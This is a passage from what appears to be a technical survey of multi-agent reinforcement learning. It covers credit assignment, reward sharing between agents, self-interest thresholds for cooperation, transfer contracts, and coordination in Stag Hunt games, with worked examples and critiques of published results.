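Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe these problems in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, the standard early source. When they trained one central learner to control two agents, sometimes only one agent became active and the other became "lazy". They illustrate this with a two-player soccer team rewarded for each goal. The weaker player usually wastes a chance when it shoots, which makes the team do worse, so that player learns to stop shooting before it has practised enough to improve. Agents that learn separately have a different problem. A teammate may score out of sight, and the agent then credits the reward to whatever it was doing at the time.

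Lazy agents and free-riders both leave work to others, but for different reasons. A selfish agent in Cleanup gains by letting others clean the river. Under a full team reward, if an agent's help would raise the team's total, it would also raise the agent's own reward, so an agent that stays idle has failed to learn to help.

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy works on Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward that follows from an action a, given what an agent has seen so far, h. They approximate the team's Q-value by a sum with one term per agent:

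Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

Training compares this sum with the team reward and adjusts all the terms together. No agent receives its own reward, but each term depends only on what its agent observes, so the term tends to reflect the part of the team reward that the agent can predict. After training, the agents can act separately, because the sum is highest when each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term.

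Sunehag and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents on seven gridworld tasks, with ten runs of each method on each task. In one task, Fetch, the team earned 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for delivering it. An agent's term rose shortly before its own deliveries, although the team reward was the same whichever agent delivered. Value decomposition did much better overall than both a central learner and separate learners trained on a team reward. But in the version of Fetch with one narrow corridor, a lazy agent still appeared unless the two agents shared their network weights.

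A plain sum also cannot represent how the value of one agent's cleaning depends on how many others are cleaning. Guo and colleagues attribute the method's weak results in their harder social dilemmas to this limitation. Counterfactual methods estimate an agent's contribution by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if it had acted differently. With language models, this takes a lot of computation because each alternative requires new text. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reduces the computation by building most of its comparisons from text the team has already generated. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) estimates a message's value by re-running the team's conversation from that point.

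Laziness can also come from details of the learning rule. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied two language-model agents that take turns on maths problems, one planning and the other carrying out the steps. Both were trained on whether the final answer was correct. The second agent ended up doing little more than copying or summarising the first agent's work, and the pair's score on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it.

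Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to dividing each attempt's update by its number of turns. A turn in a two-turn success then counts twice as much as a turn in a four-turn success, which favours skipping the discussion. The same arithmetic implies that short failures are penalised more, not less as the paper claims, so the bias towards brevity must come from successes. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. Their full method, which also rewards influential steps and useful restarts, scored 78.4.

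### Mixing own, team and population reward

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, questioned whether agents should share with the whole population at all. They split the population into small teams and gave each agent a "credo", a set of three weights that add up to 1:

training reward = ψ × own reward + φ × small team's average + ω × population's average.

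An agent with ψ = 1 is selfish, and ω = 1 gives the full team reward discussed so far. With φ = 1, an agent shares equally within its small team and ignores everyone else. The team and population averages both include the agent's own reward, so the total weight on that reward is more than ψ. In a population of six with teams of two, it is ψ + φ/2 + ω/6.

### When a small-team member should cooperate

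Radke and colleagues first analysed a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, where b is greater than c. Suppose an agent meets a teammate with probability v and otherwise meets an outsider, and has to choose before it knows which. Cooperating has these effects:

- Its own reward changes by −c.
- The average reward of the two players changes by (b − c)/2. The analysis uses this as the population term.
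- The small-team term changes by (b − c)/2 if the other player is a teammate and by −c if not. The expected change is v(b − c)/2 − (1 − v)c, which simplifies to v(b + c)/2 − c.

None of this depends on what the other player does. An agent with φ = 1 should therefore cooperate when

v ≥ 2c/(b + c).

With b = 5, the chance of meeting a teammate must be at least 33% when c = 1, 57% when c = 2 and 75% when c = 3. For a mixed credo, the three effects combine to give

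φ[v(b + c)/2 − c] + ω(b − c)/2 ≥ ψc.

The first term of the published inequality, φ[v − 2c/(b + c)], is missing a factor of (b + c)/2. The omission doesn't change the threshold for φ = 1, but it gives the small team too little influence in mixtures. With b = 5, c = 1, v = 0.5 and no weight on the population, cooperation is in an agent's interest as long as ψ is at most 1/3, but the published formula gives a limit of 1/7. Radke and colleagues accordingly state that agents in this setting already have an incentive to defect at ψ = 0.2, whereas under the corrected formula they still have an incentive to cooperate.

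The threshold also depends on how one defines the small team's reward. The analysis averages over the two players who meet, but the paper's general definition averages over all members of the small team. In a team of m, cooperating changes that average by (b − c)/m when the partner is a teammate and by −c/m when the partner is an outsider. The condition for φ = 1 then becomes v ≥ c/b, which lowers the threshold to 20%, 40% or 60% for the three costs.

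The learning experiments used 25 agents in five teams of five, with five runs per setting. These agents could see the other player's team before choosing. An agent with φ = 1 should then cooperate with teammates and defect against outsiders, whatever the value of v. With c = 1 and v = 0.2, such agents learned to cooperate with teammates, but nearly all also cooperated with outsiders, which reduced their team's total reward by 1 each time.

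Agents with φ = 1 learned to cooperate in five of nine combinations of c and v. Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less variable and that meetings with teammates gave strong positive feedback for cooperating. If so, the agents probably extended the habit of cooperating from teammates to outsiders. Poor credit assignment would then have helped the population, because the shared reward hid what agents lost by cooperating with outsiders.

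### Division of labour in Cleanup

In Cleanup, Radke and colleagues trained six agents in three teams of two. They tried 21 credos, ran each eight times, and averaged results over the last quarter of training. The table shows the weight an agent gives each reward under four of the credos.

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Own reward | Teammate's | Each outsider's | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
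| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |

The paper reports rewards after sharing, which does not change the mean. A little self-interest raised the mean reward 33% above its level under the full team reward, and a mixture with weights of 0.2 on self and 0.8 on the small team raised it by 30%. Fully selfish agents had the lowest mean reward.

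Radke and colleagues attribute the differences to how agents divided the work, using one typical run for each credo. Under the full team reward, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples, each collecting over 700 per episode. With ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, two cleaned and four picked about 600 each. With ψ = 0.2 and φ = 0.8, two of the three small teams had one cleaner and one picker each, while both members of the third picked. With φ = 0.6, only one team divided the work this way. There were then fewer than two full-time cleaners, and the four main pickers averaged just over 400 apples.

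*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022), an earlier study by the same three researchers, also found that the agents split into four pickers and two cleaners, whether they were in three teams of two or two teams of three.

The typical runs don't quite match the reported averages of 305.5 and 299.4. Four agents with 600 apples each would give a mean of 400 across the six, so those runs may have been unusually good, or fines from the punishment beam may have reduced the rewards. Picking the best of 21 credos after eight runs each also tends to exaggerate its lead. The overall pattern is more convincing because four of the top five credos gave most of their weight to the small team.

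Radke and colleagues computed the equality scores on rewards after sharing, so full team reward gets a perfect 1 by definition. The next table gives approximate scores before and after sharing, assuming that cleaners eat nothing and pickers all eat the same amount.

| Credo (ψ, φ, ω) | Pickers | Equality before sharing | Equality after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
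| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The full team reward is the most equal of the three arrangements if agents actually transfer rewards to each other. It is the least equal if sharing exists only in the training signal, because four agents do work that benefits the two who eat everything.

### Better incentives or easier learning

Better incentives are unlikely to explain the 33% gain. Under the full team reward, every agent would have received more if the group had switched from four cleaners to two. In the typical runs, the pickers ate about 2,400 apples in total with two cleaners and about 1,400 with four, so the group with four cleaners probably had apples to spare. One cleaner could then have raised the total by starting to pick, so the group was probably not stuck in a poor equilibrium that no single agent could improve.

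The agents seem to have missed an improvement that would have raised their reward even under the full team reward. Some self-interest makes it easier to find. Under the full team reward, an apple adds 0.17 to an agent's reward whoever eats it. With ψ = 0.2 and ω = 0.8, it adds 0.33 if the agent eats it and 0.13 if another agent does, so an agent that tries picking apples gets a much clearer signal.

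Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, studied the learning problem by varying the size of a single team that included the whole population and shared all rewards, so its members had the same interests at every size. In Cleanup, the average reward was highest with two or four agents and tended to fall beyond four. With four agents, the two cleaners worked on separate halves of the river, but with six, two of the three cleaners mostly covered the same stretch.

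The fall in average reward is weak evidence by itself, because larger groups divide a fixed orchard among more agents. Comparing each team with the best it could have done in a simpler game avoids this problem. In that game, one state gives a reward only after some agent has visited another state that gives none. A lone agent reached 25.2% of the optimum and a pair reached 66.5%. Pairs came closest to the ideal division of labour, while agents in larger teams learned nearly the same value for every action.

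The follow-up also proves that the information an agent gets from the team reward vanishes as the team grows. The proof relies on the shrinking variance of an average, so it would not cover a summed reward, but the √n argument above leads to a similar conclusion for both.

Guo and colleagues compare more broadly, testing several levels of reward exchange in nine games. They describe each level by how much another agent's reward counts relative to one's own, from 0 (no sharing) to 1 (full team reward). The best credo with population sharing is at 0.4 on this scale. Four of the games show how much the results vary.

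| Game | Collective return, ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coins | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |

Partial sharing has a large advantage in Clean Up, even allowing for a standard deviation of 340 between runs at ratio 0.5. Willis and colleagues also got their best Clean Up results at that ratio, although the two studies have several authors in common. In Gift Refinement, where players gain by handing tokens to others and trusting them to do the same, agents did worse when they kept some self-interest. Partial sharing gives agents a clearer signal but leaves some temptation to defect, and which effect is larger depends on the game. Results can differ even for the same game, since Willis and colleagues found partial sharing slightly better in their version of Harvest.

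A cleaner test would improve credit assignment without changing the team objective. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) does this by using individual rewards to work out who contributed, while still maximising the total. The paper notes that individual rewards can always be summed into a team reward but cannot be recovered from it. If such a method performed as well as the partly selfish agents in Radke and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, learning difficulty alone would explain those agents' advantage.

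The closest evidence is mixed. Guo and colleagues tried a centralised method that uses every agent's observations during training to estimate how well the group is doing. It performed strongly in Clean Up, as the learning explanation predicts, but did worse than separate learners trained on a team reward in Gift Refinement and one version of Harvest.

### Shared and individual reward in language-model teams

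Incentives matter more when agents hold information that only others can use. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model on such a task. Each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. Under the team reward, all agents received 1 for a success, minus up to 0.25 depending on how much text the team generated. In the comparison group, each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct.

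Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams with individual rewards. An individually rewarded agent needed the other agents' numbers but gained nothing by sending its own. These agents increasingly waited to read messages before sending any, and many eventually sent nothing.

Jha and colleagues also had teams search a branching maze for an exit that any agent could reach alone. Agents could help themselves by using teammates' reports, and success did not differ significantly between the two kinds of reward. The gap on the number task is very large, but they trained each condition only once, so the six evaluation seeds do not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

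They had eight teams attempt the same problem and compared each team's reward with the average of the eight. Based on that comparison, they gave the same credit to every piece of text a team generated, without trying to measure each agent's contribution. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule in *Avalon-M1* for groups of up to nine agents, in which a "CEO" agent hires specialists. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

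Part of the teamwork came from a separate penalty for hiring fewer specialists than allowed, and the study had no comparison group with individual rewards. Still, a single shared reward was enough for groups of nine to learn usefully. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents trained only on a team reward matched methods designed for credit assignment. Ben-Gal and Tong's result with nine agents suggests that assigning credit more precisely could still speed up such training.

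## How much reward must be shared before cooperation pays

Agents can often cooperate with less sharing than a full team reward. Under reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward, ranging from 1 (no sharing) to 1/n (team reward). Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level s* of a social dilemma as the largest share agents can keep while cooperating is still the best choice for each of them, whatever the others do. When s* is high, agents need to transfer only a small part of their rewards to make cooperation the best choice.

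In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, a defector gains 1 and a cooperator gives the other player 3. Once the players exchange reward, a defector keeps only a share s of the extra 1, while a cooperator gets back a share 1 − s of the 3 it gave. Cooperating is better when

3(1 − s) > s,

which holds for any s below 3/4, so s* = 3/4. (At exactly 3/4 the players are indifferent, so they would have to hand over slightly more than a quarter.) This threshold corresponds to a weight on others of w = 1/4, or an SVO angle of about 18°.

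Willis and colleagues also calculate s* for two other standard games, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. The table lists a player's own payoffs.

| Own choice, other's choice | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Self-interest level s\*** | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

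A player gains by defecting only against a cooperator in Chicken (greed) and only against another defector in the Stag Hunt (fear). In both cases the defector gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so cooperating is better when 2(1 − s) > s, which gives s* = 2/3 for both games.

More generally, suppose that defecting gains an agent g and costs the others L in total. Then

s* = L / (L + (n − 1)g),

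where g and L come from the situation with the strongest temptation if they depend on what the others do. The formula shows that larger groups do not always need to share more. If a cooperator's gift of 3 is split among all the others, L stays at 3, and s* falls from 3/4 with two players to 3/5 with three and 1/3 with seven. If the cooperator instead gives 3 to each of the others, L grows with the group and s* stays at 3/4.

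The fall in the share an agent keeps is less drastic than it looks, because the rest is split among more agents. At s = 1/3 in a group of seven, an agent keeps a third of its reward and each of the other six receives a ninth. The agent's own reward therefore still counts three times as much as any other agent's, the same ratio as at s = 3/4 with two players.

### Unequal transfers

Equal exchange is wasteful when agents depend on some partners more than on others. Willis and colleagues therefore also consider a transfer matrix, a table in which row i lists how agent i divides its reward among all agents, including itself. Each row sums to 1, so the transfers neither create nor destroy reward. They look for a matrix that makes cooperation the best choice for everyone and maximizes the smallest share any agent keeps of its own reward. They call this share the general self-interest level.

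In one of their examples, three players sit in a circle and each either takes 1 or gives 3 to the next player. Under equal exchange, player 2 splits the reward it gives away equally between player 1, who can help it, and player 3, who cannot. Player 1 gets back 3(1 − s)/2 from helping player 2, so cooperating is better for it only when s is below 3/5. The following matrix avoids transfers to players who cannot help the giver.

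| Share of reward from | To player 1 | To player 2 | To player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Player 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each player gives a quarter of its reward to the one player who can help it. A cooperator then gets back a quarter of 3, which equals the three quarters of 1 it would keep by defecting. Players can therefore keep 3/4 of their reward, compared with 3/5 under equal exchange. This advantage grows as the circle gets larger. With ten players, they can still keep 3/4, while equal exchange would leave them 1/4.

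When every player affects every other equally, unequal transfers bring no advantage. Willis and colleagues also analyse an intermediate case, in which a player's influence halves with each step around the circle. The share of reward that players can keep falls as the group grows, but only towards 3/7, because each player needs to transfer reward only to its two neighbours. These transfers are enough to make everyone cooperate, and more distant players benefit from a player's cooperation without giving it any reward.

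A matrix that removes the incentive to defect may still divide the rewards in a way that one player dislikes. Willis and colleagues multiply one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma by three, so that mutual cooperation earns 9 and 3. To stop the stronger player from defecting, the contract lets it keep only half its reward, and after all transfers both players end up with 6. Both do better than under mutual defection, which earns them 3 and 1, but the stronger player might reasonably demand more. Willis and colleagues suggest a neutral "lawyer" who collects the surplus and distributes it, in agreed proportions, only to players who cooperated. The players could then end up with 8 and 4, for example, and still have no incentive to defect.

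Finding the best matrix is a linear programming problem that standard software can solve. But with n players there are n × 2^(n−1) conditions, because cooperation must be in each agent's interest whatever the others choose. On a laptop, the calculation took 86 seconds for 17 players, and each additional player roughly tripled the time. The calculation is infeasible for games such as Harvest because agents there choose among a vast number of policies rather than between two moves.

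### One good equilibrium or a dominant choice

Apt and Schäfer's older measure, from *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), has a weaker requirement. They add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff, and define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium. Other equilibria, including bad ones, may remain.

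To calculate the level, they divide what a player gains by deviating from the best outcome by the resulting fall in the group's total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector gains 1 and the total falls from 6 to 4, so the selfishness level is 1/2. Adding α times the total gives a player's own payoff a weight of 1 + α and everyone else's a weight of α. This has the same effect on incentives as reward exchange with

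s = (1 + α)/(1 + nα).

| Game | Selfishness level α | Equivalent share kept | Self-interest level s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

The measures differ only in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer's definition therefore requires no sharing in this game, but Willis and colleagues object that players may still defect if they doubt each other. This objection matters for independent learners, which often start out selfish and can settle into mutual defection. If a designer can start all the agents near mutual cooperation, Apt and Schäfer's weaker requirement may be sufficient.

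Willis and colleagues also criticize the selfishness level for adding payoff without specifying its source. Apt and Schäfer had already addressed this by scaling down all payoffs until the group's total matches the original total. This scaling does not change the incentives.

Reward sharing cannot always make cooperation dominant. No amount of sharing does so in the version of Clean Up that needs three cleaners. Willis and colleagues exclude such games by requiring that each additional cooperator raise the group's total reward. They also discuss a three-player game in which the total is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal exchange at s = 3/5 makes all three such outcomes equilibria, one for each possible defector, but the players still have to work out who should defect. Unequal transfers can settle this in advance, although every player may then keep only 3/11 of its own reward.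 Cleanup poses a similar problem, because a successful group needs some agents to clean and others to eat.

In games where players can adjust their behaviour by tiny amounts, even Apt and Schäfer's requirement can be very demanding. Their selfishness level for the tragedy of the commons is infinite, so only a full team reward produces the exact optimum. Suppose two herders graze x and y animals, in scaled units, and the first earns x(1 − x − y). The total is highest when x + y = 1/2, for instance with 0.25 each. If the first herder raises x to 0.26, it gains 0.0024, while the total falls by only 0.0001. The smaller the increase, the larger the gain relative to the loss, so any remaining self-interest gives the herder a reason to graze slightly more. Such a small increase does almost no harm, however, so a useful threshold for complex games must allow for small departures from the optimum.

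### Estimating the level by training agents

In 2025, Willis and colleagues extended the self-interest level to games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate. Cooperation in these games can be partial, so they begin with a public goods game that has two degrees of cooperation. Suppose five players have a dollar each and can pay into a fund, which multiplies the first 50 cents of each contribution by 4 and the rest by 2, then divides everything equally. Contributing benefits a player when s is below the multiplier divided by the number of players. Players therefore contribute half their money once s is below 4/5 and all of it once s is below 2/5, so the threshold depends on how much cooperation one demands.

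For complex games, they take the collective return of agents trained on a team reward as the standard for full cooperation. They then look for the largest s at which agents do about as well. To make the test hard, they start from selfish agents:

1. One agent learns the game alone. The experimenters then add the other agents one at a time, and each agent trains on its own reward only.
2. Once the group is complete, the experimenters lower s in nine steps, until each agent gives every other agent's reward the same weight as its own. Training continues from the policies learned at the previous step.

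Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million moves, and the whole procedure was run with five random seeds. The agents did not share network weights, so they could specialise. Willis and colleagues argue that if even agents trained to be selfish start cooperating at some level of sharing s, then learning at that level can probably converge only to cooperative equilibria.

In Commons Harvest, the selfish agents maintained good harvests in groups of two to four. In groups of five to seven, they stripped the map and the harvest collapsed. In a larger group, an agent that overharvests bears a smaller share of the future loss.

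The next table shows what happened in groups of seven when the experimenters lowered s. Returns are averages over the five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Share kept, s | Weight on each other agent, relative to itself | SVO angle | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 50° | 208 ± 231 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 63° | 295 ± 171 | 3,646 ± 416 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 67° | 540 ± 45 | 4,173 ± 374 |
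| 0.25 | 0.50 | 72° | 510 ± 48 | 4,613 ± 439 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 74° | 524 ± 30 | 4,289 ± 674 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | 77° | – | 4,313 ± 504 |

Willis and colleagues set the threshold, s*, at the largest s whose average return was not significantly worse than the best average in that game. They used Dunnett's test, which compares several averages with a single reference. The threshold was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents therefore need an angle of about 63° to 67° in the first game and 67° to 72° in the second. Both ranges are well above the 45° that many papers call "prosocial", but below the 80.5° of a team reward for seven agents.

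Between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29, the average return in Commons Harvest almost doubled and the large differences between seeds mostly disappeared. In Clean Up, the return instead rose gradually, as one would expect if agents clean a little more whenever they share a little more.

In recordings of Clean Up from one seed, three agents trained without sharing cleaned at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with reward exchange, one of the three had become the full-time cleaner mentioned earlier. At s = 0.25, if the other six ate equal shares of 4,613 apples, the cleaner would receive about 577, which is 14% less than the 673 or so that each of the others would receive.

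### Externality Mushrooms

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has five players and four kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all the players, and a blue one gives 3, divided among everyone except the eater. Eating an orange one destroys red mushrooms. Eating a mushroom of any colour makes more of that colour grow.

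The mushroom game is not a social dilemma by Willis and colleagues' definition, which requires that every additional cooperator help the group. It resembles one because a player gets 1 from a red mushroom and only 0.4 from a green one, although the green one is worth more to the group. But reward exchange brought no improvement, and returns fell slightly as agents shared more. Willis and colleagues then mixed cooperative and defecting policies in different proportions and found that the total return was highest with one defector among the five players.

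They explain that even a selfish player benefits from eating green mushrooms, because more green ones then grow and the player gets 0.4 each time another player eats one. This benefit arrives so late that agents that started in a group of five did not discover it and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that started alone easily learned to eat green mushrooms, because a solitary player gets the full 2 from each one, and they kept the habit when the others arrived.

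The agents trained in the group from the start looked greedy but were failing to pursue their own interests. An experimenter who had trained only those agents could easily have concluded that they needed to share rewards. Guo and colleagues do find a large benefit from sharing in their version of the game. The collective return was 232 under individual rewards, 415 when each other agent's reward counted half as much as one's own, and 398 under a team reward. They don't describe introducing players gradually, which may well explain the difference in results, although their maps also differ.

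### How reliable the thresholds are

Learning problems can bias the estimate of s* in either direction. Agents may fail to learn to cooperate at a level of sharing where cooperating would already benefit them, which makes s* look too low. A team reward can also produce lazy agents, so the return it yields is too easy to match, which makes s* look too high. Willis and colleagues guard against the second problem by comparing each return with the best return instead of the one under the team reward.

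The threshold can depend heavily on the standard used to define it. In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues obtained a return of 1,260 when each other agent's reward counted a quarter as much as one's own. That exceeds their team-reward result of 970, so by the original definition the threshold would be at least s = 0.4, or an angle of at most 56°. But agents reached the best return, 1,780, only at a ratio of 0.5, or s = 0.25. Guo and colleagues pick the smallest ratio that achieves 95% of the best return. By that rule, their open version of Harvest needs a full team reward, whereas Willis and colleagues found a ratio of 0.4 sufficient in theirs. A ratio of 0.75 earned 393 in Guo and colleagues' game, against 420 for the team reward, so it fell short of the 95% cutoff by only 6 points, far less than the variation between runs.

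The estimated ranges also depend on the significance cut-off. Willis and colleagues treated a return as worse when the p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value at s = 0.29 was 0.06, so the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have moved that game's range up to 0.29–0.33, the same as for Commons Harvest. The data therefore do not establish that Clean Up requires more sharing than Commons Harvest. With only five seeds, the test also has little power to detect real shortfalls, which tends to make s* look higher than it is.

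The order of training is another possible source of error, because agents at a lower s had trained for longer. Separate validation runs help rule out training time as the whole explanation. In these runs, Willis and colleagues took policies that had learned the game alone, put them straight into groups of seven, and trained them at a fixed s. The agents learned to cooperate at s* and under a team reward, but not without sharing. In both games s* gave the best performance, plausibly because agents could still see the effects of their own actions.

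Agents in the validation runs also learned to cooperate at a share slightly above the estimated range, but more slowly. The estimates are therefore best read as the amount of sharing that gets selfish agents to unlearn their habits within a given training time. Agents without selfish habits may need less.

### Contracts have to bind

If the agents belong to different owners, reward exchange works only when everyone transfers the agreed share. Suppose two players agree on s = 3/4 and both cooperate. Each has earned 3 and owes the other 0.75. If only one withholds the transfer, that player ends with 3.75 and the other with 2.25, so the decision to transfer is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both expect the other to withhold, they again have their original reason to defect. Willis and colleagues suggest securing the transfers through legal contracts, blockchain programs that make them automatically,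 or software agents that can inspect each other's code before they play.

Players may refuse to sign even an enforceable contract. In Chicken, a player who is sure that the other will cooperate can earn 4 by defecting, and so has no reason to sign a contract that leads to 3. An agent that shares its reward while its partners keep all of theirs can be exploited.

In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) study a different kind of contract, in which players pay each other only for sticking to an agreed action. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator therefore raises a player's reward by 0.4 and lowers the other's by 0.6. A promise to pay the other player between 0.4 and 0.6 for cooperating is enough to offset their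 gain from defecting, and no more than the promiser would lose if they defected. If both players make the same promise and cooperate, the payments cancel out.

A player can exploit these promises if it can change its offer and its action together. It can pay the other player 0.2 to cooperate and then defect, earning 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 rather than 0.6. Liu and colleagues prevent this with a mediator who makes the payments and the agreed actions binding as a single package. They prove that such a mediator can make the outcome with the highest total payoff a Nash equilibrium in any finite game, without adding money from outside.

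If payments depend on what players do, someone has to check each player's actions before releasing them. Reward exchange avoids this check because players hand over the same share of their reward whatever they do. It requires only that rewards be visible and that no player can keep more than the agreed share. A designer who trains all the agents can meet both requirements by writing the shares into the training signal.

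### Learning how much to share

A designer can also change the share during training. In OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, each agent's own reward initially made up 76% of its training signal. By the end, each agent's signal weighted all five agents' rewards equally, at 20% each. OpenAI's researchers set this schedule by hand. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), the agents learn the shares themselves.

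Gemp and colleagues start from the price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much selfishness harms a group. In a game where players want to minimise their losses, it is the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss possible. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as perfect coordination. The exact value is impractical to calculate in complex games, so they derive an upper limit that agents can estimate from how their losses change during learning.

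The agents share their rewards through a transfer matrix, and each agent controls its own row. In the experiments, each agent starts by keeping 99% of its reward. It then makes a small random change to its row and tests it for a random number of training steps. If its return falls during the trial, it shifts its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

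The first test of the idea was a road network with four drivers. Without a shortcut, the drivers spread over two routes and each trip takes 65 minutes. Once the shortcut opens, each driver saves time by taking it, but when all four take it, the trip takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/65, or about 1.23. Selfish learners ended up with the 80-minute trips, while drivers who learned to share their losses came close to the optimum on average. The method also solved a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In both games, the agents who learned to share could calculate exactly how to adjust their shares, without trial and error.

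Trial and error worked less smoothly in the two-player game Coins. Returns approached those of full cooperation, but agents often learned to cooperate, lapsed for a while and then recovered. During the lapse in one run, both agents went back to giving more weight to their own rewards.

In a five-player version of Cleanup, agents that learned their own reward shares achieved higher returns than selfish agents, both individually and as a group. They took turns cleaning and eating, and all five earned something from the game itself. When agents were trained on a team reward instead, two always cleaned while three ate. If rewards are shared only during training, taking turns is fairer than relying on permanent cleaners.

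Willis and colleagues note that these agents still earned less in total than fully cooperative ones, and attribute this to the method's penalty for sharing. But Gemp and colleagues set that penalty to zero in every learning experiment except Coins, so it cannot explain the shortfall in Cleanup. The update rule is a more likely cause, because agents change their shares mainly when their returns are falling, and a group with steady, mediocre returns gets little signal to share more. Lowering s in fixed steps, as in the 2025 experiments, does not depend on such a signal, but someone must impose the same schedule on every agent.

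## Prosocial agents in coordination games

Independent learners in a Stag Hunt often settle into mutual defection, although mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium and gives everyone a higher reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied whether agents that give weight to their partner's reward are more likely to reach the cooperative equilibrium, and whether one such agent is enough.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

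The game takes its name from a story by Rousseau in which several hunters track a stag together and any of them could leave to catch a passing hare. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version, the safe alternative is foraging for mushrooms. The table lists a player's own payoffs, with the numbers used in the example below.

| Own choice, partner's choice | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt, hunt | h | 2 |
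| Forage, hunt | c | 1 |
| Forage, forage | m | 1 |
| Hunt, forage | g | −2 |

Peysakhovich and Lerer call any game with h > c ≥ m > g a generalized Stag Hunt, where h is each player's payoff when both hunt, c is the payoff for foraging while the other hunts, m is each player's payoff when both forage, and g is the payoff for hunting alone. A lone hunter does worst because the stag gores it. Joint hunting and joint foraging are both equilibria.

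John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced two ways to compare such equilibria, payoff dominance and risk dominance. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) defines the payoff-dominant equilibrium as the one that gives both players a higher payoff, and the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one whose actions are best against a partner who is equally likely to choose either option. In the example, joint hunting is payoff-dominant, but foraging is risk-dominant because it earns 1 against such a partner, while hunting earns 0 on average.

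If a selfish player thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, it should hunt when 2p − 2(1 − p) ≥ 1, which means p must be at least 0.75. In general, the threshold is

p* = (m − g) / (h + m − g − c).

Foraging is risk-dominant when p* is above 0.5, and hunting is risk-dominant when p* is below 0.5. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper reverses these two conditions. The penalty g raises the threshold even though no player incurs it in either equilibrium. The Stag Hunt of the previous section had a threshold of exactly 0.5, so neither of its equilibria was risk-dominant.

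### Why learners settle for the safe option

Suppose each player hunts when its estimate of p is above p*, and raises or lowers that estimate after seeing what its partner does. If both players start above p*, they hunt, grow more confident and keep hunting, while if both start below it, they forage permanently. If they start on opposite sides, the result depends on whose estimate crosses p* first. A higher p* shrinks the basin of attraction of joint hunting.

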